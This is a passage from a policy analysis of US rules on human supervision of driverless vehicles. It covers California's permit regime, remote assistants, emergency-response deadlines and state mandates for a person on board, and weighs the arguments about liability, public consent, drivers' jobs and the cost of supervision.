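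Fischer lists remote assistance among the docket's topics, along with emergency responders, safety management systems and what happens after a crash. NHTSA had also discussed the components of a safety case at a workshop in November 2025. A chapter on remote assistance could give companies and states a shared description of good practice, but companies would not have to follow it. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA urged states not to turn the recommendations into law.

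NHTSA has been more forceful about emergency scenes. In a letter dated 8 July 2026, it told developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. It called this a "functional insufficiency", not a rare event. The letter set no performance standard, but NHTSA told developers to bring solutions to meetings that month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to act.

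Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would turn some of this pressure into law. Fischer describes its main requirements:

- The company must run an emergency hotline at all hours and meet a 30-second response standard.
- The company must keep its vehicles out of an emergency area for up to 72 hours, and must comply within two minutes of a notice.
- NHTSA must issue a rule within two years on how vehicles support emergency responders.

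Mullin had introduced the bill by the end of July 2026. Companies that broke its rules could face civil penalties. In practice, the hotline would require companies to have staff on duty at all hours, but the bill would not require anyone to watch a vehicle that had caused no trouble.

Other federal proposals could weaken state supervision rules. On 22 July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. Depending on the law's wording, a company that joined might no longer have to follow a state rule requiring a person on board. Duffy also asked for mandatory safety management systems, national data sharing and an end to restrictive caps on deployment.

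Duffy made these requests as Congress was preparing to replace the transport funding law that was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A House committee had already advanced a replacement, the BUILD America 250 Act, which included a framework for automated commercial vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) lists several other options for Congress, from changing how NHTSA evaluates automated vehicles to scaling back federal requirements.

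### California's path from a safety driver to deployment

In California, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can remove the driver. A robotaxi company must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, according to Inside Global Tech.

When California's DMV first allowed driverless testing in 2018, a person had to supervise the driving remotely and be able to take control, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *California Allows Autonomous Test Vehicles to Operate without a Driver*. The DMV defined a test vehicle partly by its need for "a human test driver or a remote operator to continuously supervise" it. The department's *Express Terms*, a draft of the new rules, deletes this phrase.

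The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 instead define an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive within its operational design domain (ODD) without a person controlling it or monitoring its driving. The DMV can judge whether a vehicle meets this definition using demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage, so a company can't avoid the rules just by calling its system driver assistance. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since 2018.

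The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* governs testing, and its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* governs deployment. The table shows the path for a vehicle meant to operate without a driver.

| Phase | Person in the driver's seat | Road miles a car needs first | Road miles a heavy truck needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | None, but tests in controlled conditions | None, but tests in controlled conditions |
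| Driverless testing | No | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Deployment | No | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver |

In the first phase, a test driver supervises the vehicle in real time. The company must train its test drivers, including on how to recover from dangerous situations. Members of the public may ride in test vehicles, but the company may not charge them.

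The 50,000-mile requirement for cars can show very little about safety. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a driver would have an 83% chance of covering the distance without an injury crash. A vehicle with ten times that crash rate would still have a 15% chance. The requirement may expose a very poor prototype, but the DMV needs other evidence to tell a good vehicle from a mediocre one.

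Most of that evidence is in the safety case, which the company must describe in its permit applications. For the phases without a driver, the description must cover remote support, including what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond and what they can see. The company must also report the average and longest connection delays and how it tested that its operation can cope with them. The rules do not guarantee that the DMV will publish this information.

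The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department asks for a description of the evidence, not all of it, because the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The department also removed a phrase about "compliance with" safety disciplines because no single standard covers an ADS. It may consult outside experts. Before it approves deployment, it must be satisfied that the ADS poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death. The rules give no figure for this risk and, unlike EU law, do not define it by comparison with human drivers, so much depends on the judgement of the DMV's staff.

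The DMV also changed the rules for reporting test drivers' takeovers. Companies used to report every time the automated mode switched off. The department found these reports of little use for judging safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report only takeovers made in response to a malfunction that stops the ADS from driving reliably.

The old count was a poor measure, but the new one could omit important cases. If a test driver takes over because the ADS is about to enter a closed lane, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, since all the system's parts were working. The DMV needs to know about such mistakes before it lets the company remove the driver.

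### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

California distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants in much the same way as SAE International's standard does. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles aligned its definitions with that standard after the industry objected to its first draft. A remote assistant's role includes alerting the automated driving system that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition.

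| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the vehicle and held for at least three years | Valid |
| Driving record | Few violations, no injury crash while at fault, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | The company certifies the person for each type of task | The company certifies the person for each type of request |
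| Fatigue | The company describes how it will reduce the risk | No requirement |
| Power to stop the vehicle | Yes, in its current path | Yes, in its current path |
| Extra rules for heavy trucks | Limits on working hours, drug and alcohol testing, commercial licence standards | None of these |

The original proposal would have required permits for both groups, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The lighter rules for assistants make sense if the ADS checks their advice. A clean driving record is also weak evidence that someone can interpret a camera image correctly. The assistant who misidentified the school bus in Austin needed to recognise its signals on a screen. Companies can test that skill directly, but they design the test and decide who passes.

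Because the two roles carry such different requirements, a company has a reason to describe its staff as assistants. The DMV asks for a description and photographs of the controls they use, such as steering wheels, joysticks and keyboards. Shi and colleagues showed that equipment alone does not determine which role someone performs, so the DMV would also need to know what the software does with each input.

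The rules do not require remote staff to work in the United States, and they require assistants only to have a "valid driver's license", without specifying who must have issued it. They therefore do not clearly rule out Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines. The rules also do not limit the number of vehicles per person, whereas China does for some taxis. Each company chooses how many assistants must be available, but it has to explain how it decides.

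California requires every assistant to be able to stop a vehicle, which is the main ability a real-time supervisor would need, but does not require assistants to watch for reasons to do so. The company must continuously monitor the vehicle's status and communication link, but software can do much of this work because the rules require "a system and process". California's requirement is therefore close to the third of the four possible rules, a person on call for many vehicles.

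### Thirty seconds for a fire crew, no limit for the vehicle

Since 1 July 2026, companies with driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds have had to certify that they meet response times for emergency officials. Staff must answer within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and on a two-way voice device that an official can use beside the vehicle. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a call centre that only takes messages would not comply. Staff must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

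The 30-second rule addresses the long waits that San Francisco's dispatchers had on Waymo's hotline during the blackout. It will be hardest to meet in another citywide emergency, when many officials may call at once, so companies will need enough staff to handle those calls.

In California, local emergency officials can order driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area, and the company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet. If its vehicles violate the order, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Cities have this power only during an emergency. In autumn 2026 California also enacted Senate Bill 1246, which deals with driverless vehicles that block emergency responders.

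None of these deadlines applies when the vehicle itself asks for help. A robotaxi could wait ten minutes at a dark traffic signal for an assistant without breaching the 30-second rule, as long as no official called. The rules set no maximum response time for these requests, but the company must describe its response times in the safety case, so the DMV could object if they were too long.

The new reports on stranded vehicles leave a similar gap. Companies with driverless test permits must report "immobilizations" every month, meaning cases where a vehicle stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. A vehicle that starts driving again after an assistant's answer doesn't count. Of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the blackout, at most 63 would have met the definition, so an official who saw only those reports would have missed most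 of the disruption.

### When California can put a person back in the vehicle

The DMV can restrict a permit without suspending it. It can reduce a fleet's size, operating area or hours, and it can require a test driver or support worker in the vehicles. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose these measures immediately. The restriction ends once the company satisfies the DMV that it has dealt with the problem.

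Whether California requires human supervision therefore depends on evidence. A company can operate without anyone on board after validation, but it can lose that permission if its vehicles prove less safe than it claimed. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes in November 2026, the DMV barred them from freeways. Under the rules, it could instead have allowed freeway trips with a test driver on board.

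Barring the cars from freeways was safer for passengers than relying on a driver to notice each mistake in time. The rules also allow the DMV to require "support personnel" instead of a test driver. This person could help passengers or talk to the police but might be unable to prevent a crash, so the DMV would need to specify what the person must be able to do.

### Heavy trucks in California

Before April 2026, California did not allow driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, even for testing. The new rules let companies apply for permits but require 500,000 test miles in each phase, ten times as many as for cars. Up to 400,000 of those miles may come from other states if the company supplies the same reports. Ten trucks that each drove 500 miles a day would complete a phase in 100 days.

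The rules keep driverless trucks off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots, ports of delivery or charging stations. The DMV's stated reason is that residential streets, school zones and city centres are complex. The rules also bar driverless trucks from household removals and from carrying oversize loads, bulk liquids in tankers or hazardous materials that require a warning placard. These limits reduce the harm that a mistake could cause, whether or not anyone is supervising.

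When a truck's planned route is closed and nobody is on board, a remote driver or assistant must follow the directions of police or road workers. Remote staff may not rely only on an ordinary mapping service to choose another route, because it might send the truck under a low bridge or over a road that cannot bear its weight. They may use the alternative route only when safety requires the truck to keep moving, not to save a delivery.

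Some federal rules for trucks also assume that someone is on board. For example, the driver of a truck that stops on a highway must set out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, within ten minutes. This rule was not written with supervision in mind, but it came close to requiring a human in every truck. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead of the warning devices. The federal truck regulator refused in December 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

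### Texas and the states with few rules

Texas requires much less evidence in advance. Since 2026, under a law passed in 2025, a company has needed authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The company declares, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. Unlike California's rules, the law does not require a set number of test miles, a phase with a safety driver or a safety case.

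The company must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with its vehicles, including how to contact a "fleet support specialist" who is available whenever the vehicles are operating. Texas therefore also requires a person on call, but sets no qualifications for the job. If a vehicle endangers the public, the department can restrict or suspend the authorisation.

California and Texas differ mainly in when an official first examines a company's evidence. In California, the DMV reviews the safety case before the company removes the driver. Texas mostly accepts the company's declarations and intervenes if something goes wrong. The Texas approach takes a careful company less time, but a careless one could put a poor vehicle on the road before anyone in government had looked closely at it. Texas therefore relies heavily on learning about problems quickly.

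Most states have even fewer rules on remote staff. North Carolina's transport department surveyed 13 states and the District of Columbia and found few rules that address remote operation. The Transportation Research Board's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving*, which describes a project managed by Ohio's transport department, notes that many state laws on automated driving do not mention remote users, and that those that do require only a valid licence. It adds that no state requires companies to tell passengers when a remote driver is controlling the vehicle.

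Some places, including the District of Columbia, are still deciding what to require. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), a review for the District's transport department (DDOT), compares state laws to help the District write a comprehensive framework.

In Transport Topics' *Why Remote Control Isn't Required for Self-Driving Vehicles*, developers warn that requiring remote control would be expensive and ineffective and could slow innovation, and experts point to delays in the cellular connection. These delays are a good reason not to require remote driving at normal speeds, but they hardly affect answers to requests from stopped vehicles. A state could therefore require companies to answer such requests, and could set a maximum waiting time, which even California has not done.

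### Proposals for a person on board

Several cities and states have considered requiring a person in the vehicle. Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator on board and a study of how automated vehicles would affect the city. Supporters cited safety and the jobs of professional drivers. A proposal in Minneapolis in September 2026 also called for a person on board.

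New York law assumes a human driver. It requires drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel, and companies that test automated vehicles must have a licensed person inside. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the following month. The requirements stayed in place because the plan lacked support in the legislature, not because anyone had shown that a particular vehicle needed supervision.

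In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require a trained safety operator in every automated truck of 10,001 pounds or more. Mishra (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to keep driverless heavy trucks off the state's roads. Its supporters, including the Teamsters union, argued that it would protect road users and drivers' jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which he considered unnecessary because the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the trucks. The DMV used that authority to write the 2026 rules, which require a safety driver only for the first phase of testing.

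Kentucky's legislature legalised driverless vehicles in 2024, overriding the governor's veto, but required a human driver in the heaviest trucks until the end of July 2026. The fixed end date helps companies and workers plan, but the requirement ends then whether or not the trucks have become safe enough. California, by contrast, lets a company remove the driver only after reviewing the company's evidence.

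The effect of any rule requiring a person on board also depends on what that person must be able to do. If a city requires only an adult in the vehicle, a company could employ an attendant who helps passengers but cannot brake. If the city requires someone who can take over the driving, robotaxis without manual controls, such as Zoox's, could not operate there, even though NHTSA has exempted Zoox's vehicles from the federal standards. Zoox could then ask a court to decide whether the city had regulated the vehicle's operation or its design.

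## Responsibility, public consent and jobs as reasons for a human supervisor

Many people who want a human in each vehicle would want one even if the human prevented no crashes. They argue that someone must answer for each trip, that some decisions need human judgement, that the public never agreed to driverless cars, or that drivers need their jobs. Opponents reply that requiring a human supervisor costs money and could cause deaths by delaying safer vehicles.

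### Someone to answer for each trip

The argument from responsibility runs as follows:

1. When a vehicle injures someone, somebody must answer for it.
2. Software cannot answer for anything, and in a large company it may be hard to find any one person whose decision caused the injury.
3. Each trip therefore needs a named person who was in a position to prevent the harm.

But a supervisor may not have been in such a position. A person with little control over an automated system can still absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, *Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Elish called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air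 France airliner and the safety driver in the Tempe crash.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the crumple zone idea, since the safety driver had some control and failed to use it because she was not watching the road. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, according to Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles*. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Uber settled with the victim's family but faced no criminal charge. The idea does apply to the other causes of the crash, since nobody was convicted for switching off the Volvo's emergency braking or for making the ADS wait one second before it braked.

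Even a quick remote supervisor often cannot brake in time for a pedestrian who steps into the road. A law that held the supervisor responsible for the pedestrian's death would punish someone for having ordinary human reaction times.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that supervisors should answer only for their own carelessness, and the company for everything else. That is fair to the supervisor, but supporters who say this give up their original argument. If the company can answer for harm that no supervisor could have prevented, it can also answer for harm on trips with no supervisor.

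### Making the company answer as the driver

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A court could find it negligent whenever it drove with less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would have shown in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence. Koopman and Widen also set out how to divide the fault when the computer hands control to a human.

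Suppose a robotaxi enters a closed lane and injures a road worker. Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms* explains that under one form of product liability, the worker has to prove that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care in planning or designing the vehicle. That could mean hiring experts to examine the software. If the experts cost $100,000 and the worker could recover only $40,000 for the injury, the worker has no financial reason to sue. Under the Computer Driver proposal, the worker only has to show that an attentive driver would have seen the cones and stopped. The company would be liable even if its fleet had a better overall record than human drivers.

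One objection is that paying damages isn't the same as answering for a death. A company can treat damages as a running cost, whereas a driver who kills someone through carelessness may go to prison. This is a good reason to want criminal penalties as well, but they can fall on the people who made the decisions, or on the manufacturer, as in France. Convicting a supervisor would not punish an executive who had approved a dangerous design.

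The proposal may also leave the pedestrian with nothing if an attentive human would have hit them too, because the Computer Driver was then not negligent. Germany and Switzerland avoid this by making the vehicle's keeper liable even without fault. Neither approach requires anyone to watch the vehicle. A supervisor could even weaken the company's accountability, because its lawyers could blame the supervisor unless the law prevented it.

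### Breaking a rule or reading a gesture

A good driver sometimes has to depart from the usual traffic rules, for instance by crossing a solid line to get round an obstruction or by going through a red light when a police officer waves them on. In *Statement for the Record*, Regan (2026) cites such cases on behalf of the transport unions in the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, and argues that a human must always be able to intervene because nobody can predict and program for every emergency. Regan therefore wants qualified operators to be required on board every vehicle used for public transport, where they would also deal with violence and medical crises.

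Regan is right that no programmer can foresee everything, but a vehicle that detects a situation it can't interpret can stop and contact a person. Under German law, a technical supervisor on call already decides whether a vehicle may break a traffic rule. The person deciding needs to see the scene and have the authority to decide, but doesn't need to have watched the earlier part of the journey.

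The case for a watcher is stronger when the vehicle doesn't detect that it needs help. Regan cites a Waymo that failed to recognise road flares in Los Angeles in January 2026 and drove its passenger into an active fire scene. A person on call would probably have received no request for help, but a watcher would have had some chance of stopping the vehicle in time, because emergency scenes often come into view gradually. If an officer is visible from 60 metres and the vehicle approaches at 30 km/h, the watcher has about six and a half seconds to notice that it is not slowing and start braking.

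This argument, however, is about detecting danger rather than human judgement as such. If the ADS can reliably detect flares and officers, it does not need to know what they mean, because someone on call can interpret them. A developer can test that ability, and a city can order the fleet to keep away from a fire.

Regan's examples from inside the vehicle support a job other than supervising the driving. On a bus with 40 passengers, an employee can separate two people who are fighting or start first aid, which nobody in a control room can do. That is a good reason to have staff on buses, but they could do this work without watching the road. This reason does not apply to a delivery van with no passengers.

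### Whether the public has agreed

Pedestrians and cyclists bear some of the risk of driverless vehicles without choosing to ride in them. According to the argument from consent, companies should not impose a new risk on people who have not agreed to it, and the public has so far accepted these vehicles only with a human in charge. Regan writes that companies are using citizens as "guinea pigs". On this view, a supervisor should stay until the public agrees to vehicles without one.

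Several recent polls are relevant to what the public has accepted. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports an automated telephone poll by Liaison Strategies. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala) presents a national survey from the University of Texas. The Teamsters published polls of voters in California and Illinois. Air Freight News reprinted the California release, and Capitol Fax's *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (2026) gives the sample for the Illinois poll.

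| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison Strategies, November 2026 | 1,000 Toronto residents | Allow Waymo to test with a human driver? | 64% support |
| Liaison Strategies, November 2026 | The same people | Allow paid rides with no human driver? | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| University of Texas, February–March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | Want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong? | 74% agree |
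| Tulchin Research, for California | California voters | Require a trained human safety operator in any self-driving truck or delivery vehicle? | 79% support |
| Impact Research, January 2026 | 600 likely Illinois voters | Allow any driverless cars or trucks on the state's roads? | Nearly two-thirds oppose |

The Toronto poll is the most useful because the same people answered questions about vehicles with and without a driver. But one question was about testing and the other about a paid service, so some of the 28-point drop in support may reflect dislike of the service. Asked what should happen next, 35% wanted testing to continue with a driver and no public driverless rides, 30% wanted to try driverless rides in selected areas, 18% wanted testing to end and 11% wanted an ongoing paid service.

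The 74% in the national survey wanted to be able to take control themselves, which is different from wanting the company to employ a supervisor. Giving passengers control would be hard in a robotaxi, where the passenger may be drunk or a child. Unfamiliarity does not seem to explain the wish for control. Batur and Pendyala found that people who had ridden in an automated vehicle were as likely to want manual control as people who had not, even though 72% of the riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of the others.

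No question in the table mentions a remote supervisor, a person on call, the cost of a human or the vehicles' crash record. The polls are good evidence that people want a human involved, but weak evidence about which rule they would choose.

Defenders of driverless vehicles can object that nobody agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. If a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous human driver, the pedestrian is better off and has little to complain about. Waymo has had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its human benchmark, but public opinion doesn't match this evidence. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 61% of the 1,112 US citizens surveyed thought a car driven by an average person was safer to meet at a crosswalk, and 11% chose a driverless car.

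Even if the risk is lower, people can reasonably want a say in how a company uses their streets, and they have some reason to distrust safety figures that mostly come from the company. In the national survey, as many people wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport as wanted manual control.

The public can consent to driverless vehicles without requiring a supervisor. If an elected council votes to allow robotaxis with nobody watching, its residents have consented in the way that they consent to most risks on the road. The argument from consent therefore supports letting the public decide, and it counts against laws such as Texas's that stop cities from deciding, but it doesn't determine whether the public should require supervisors. Texans also want other safeguards. In a campaign group's poll reported by FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), at least 80% of respondents in three cities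 supported making companies report all collisions.

Passengers who prefer a driver can often choose one. At equal prices, 71% of the Toronto respondents chose a car with a driver and 15% chose Waymo. When Waymo cost $5 less than a $20 ride, 27% chose it. Pedestrians can't choose whether the cars around them have drivers, so the argument from consent is stronger for them than for passengers.

### Protecting drivers' jobs

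Unions have openly wanted a human operator partly to preserve jobs. In 2025 they backed California's Assembly Bill 33, which would have required a trained operator in automated vehicles that deliver goods directly to homes or businesses. The Teamsters (2025) called regulation "essential to protecting jobs". The California Labor Federation, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that over half a million Californians drive for a living and that companies want to replace them to raise profits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025).

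Minneapolis councillors made a similar case for requiring a safety monitor in every robotaxi. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that jobs mattered more to the proposal than safety. Supporters said the requirement would protect thousands of rideshare jobs. Waymo called it a "de facto ban" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). The council passed the rules, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them as a back-door ban. In October 2026 seven members voted to override him, two fewer than they needed (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). The Teamsters have had more success in state legislatures, where they helped defeat bills in six states in 2026 that would have allowed driverless vehicles (Pluribus News, *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous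 vehicle bills*).

The jobs argument is that driverless vehicles will displace drivers faster than they can find comparable work, that the government may slow a technology to protect workers from such a loss, and that requiring an operator would preserve the jobs. A person in every vehicle would indeed preserve a lot of work. Waymo's cars drive about 208 million miles a year, which at an average of 30 km/h takes 11.2 million hours, or about 5,600 full-time jobs. Remote supervision at China's ratio of one person to three vehicles would preserve about 1,900 jobs.

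The main objection is that a safety rule is a poor tool for employment policy. It creates jobs watching for errors that almost never come, a task that people do badly, and those jobs may not go to the drivers who lost theirs. The rule also ought to end once the vehicles are safe enough, even if drivers still need work. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, points out that elevators used to have drivers too, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*.

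Some policies would help drivers more directly than requiring a human supervisor. Regan wants Congress to require workforce development plans from transport agencies that buy automated vehicles with federal money. A levy of ten cents a mile on Waymo's fleet would raise about $21 million a year, enough to retrain 2,100 drivers at $10,000 each.

The unions can answer that nobody has enacted such a levy. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who wrote AB 33, complained that the industry promised new jobs without a clear plan for moving workers into them. The bill would also have required the California DMV to report on safety and employment by 2031, or five years after testing began, and to recommend whether to keep the operator requirement. The unions' answer is fair when someone offers retraining only as a reason to reject the mandate. But it supports bargaining over compensation, and the bargain need not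 require a person to sit in a vehicle.

Supporters and opponents also disagree about whether such rules amount to a ban. Aguiar-Curry said that AB 33 "doesn't ban or delay AV deployment", in a statement from California Assembly Democrats (2025). The committee's analysis contradicts this for at least one company, Nuro, which had a permit for a delivery vehicle with no room for an operator. The bill would have taken that vehicle off the road. In the same analysis, the committee asked whether it made sense to forbid driverless deliveries of goods while allowing driverless vehicles to carry people. A good justification for that distinction would have to be based on jobs rather than safety.

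When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second bill on heavy trucks in 2024, he rejected the idea that innovation and worker protection must conflict. He also said the bill's backers had turned down his suggested amendments.

### What a mandate costs if the vehicles are safe

The industry's case against AB 33 was that human drivers kill too many people. Its trade associations wrote that "the status quo for safety is unacceptable and AB 33 would lock it in", and cited more than 40,000 American traffic deaths in 2023. That total is a poor guide to the effect of one rule, because Waymo's whole fleet drives only about one in every 14,000 of the miles that Americans drive. If its death rate is 80% below the human rate, a rule that kept it off the road for a year would lead to about two more deaths.

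A delay would matter far more for a larger industry. Suppose a mandate makes trips too expensive to offer, so that companies drive *M* fewer robotaxi miles. The number of additional deaths is

*deaths = M × (s × h − a)*

Here *h* is the human death rate per mile, *a* is the robotaxis' rate, and *s* is the number of human-driven miles each robotaxi mile would have replaced. *s* is less than 1 if passengers would otherwise have taken a train, or if robotaxis drive more miles without passengers than the cars they replace.

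In the table, *M* is 10 billion miles, about 48 times what Waymo drives in a year, and *h* is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers would cause 110 deaths over that distance.

| Robotaxis' death rate | Effect of the delay if *s* = 1 | Effect of the delay if *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% below the human rate | 88 more deaths | 44 more deaths |
| One-third below | 37 more deaths | 7 fewer deaths |
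| Equal | No change | 44 fewer deaths |
| 50% above | 55 fewer deaths | 99 fewer deaths |

The same delay can therefore lead to dozens more deaths or dozens fewer. The one-third figure is close to an older IIHS estimate the committee quoted, of the share of crashes due to human error that automated vehicles would avoid because they perceive better and are never incapacitated. At that rate, whether a delay increases or reduces deaths depends on what the robotaxis replace.

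Waymo's vehicles have driven too few miles for anyone to tell from the number of deaths which row applies to them, but their record on serious crashes makes the top row by far the most plausible. Outsiders can't tell which row applies to companies that don't publish their mileage.

A mandate might instead leave the vehicles in service and add only the cost of supervisors' wages. At $25 an hour and 30 km/h, a supervisor in each vehicle costs $1.34 a mile, or about $280 million a year for Waymo's present fleet. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions about how many crashes supervisors prevent and cause, they would have to watch for 99,000 hours, at a cost of about $2.5 million, to avoid one crash at Waymo's crash rate. Human drivers have roughly 370 crashes of this kind for every death, so if supervisors prevent deaths in the same proportion, each life saved costs about $900 million. The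 US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million when it assesses new rules.

The result reverses for a poor ADS. Avoiding one of the early prototype's crashes takes only 1,100 hours of supervision and costs $27,500, or about $10 million per life saved, which is within the department's limit. These estimates leave out injuries and damage, so they understate the value of supervision, but probably not by enough to justify it at Waymo's claimed level of safety.

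The industry's argument about lives lost to delay is much stronger against a permanent supervision requirement, or one with no clear way to end it, than against a short one for vehicles whose safety is still uncertain. Supervising the first million miles of a new service would cost about $1.3 million, which is unlikely to delay a company that intends to run thousands of vehicles.
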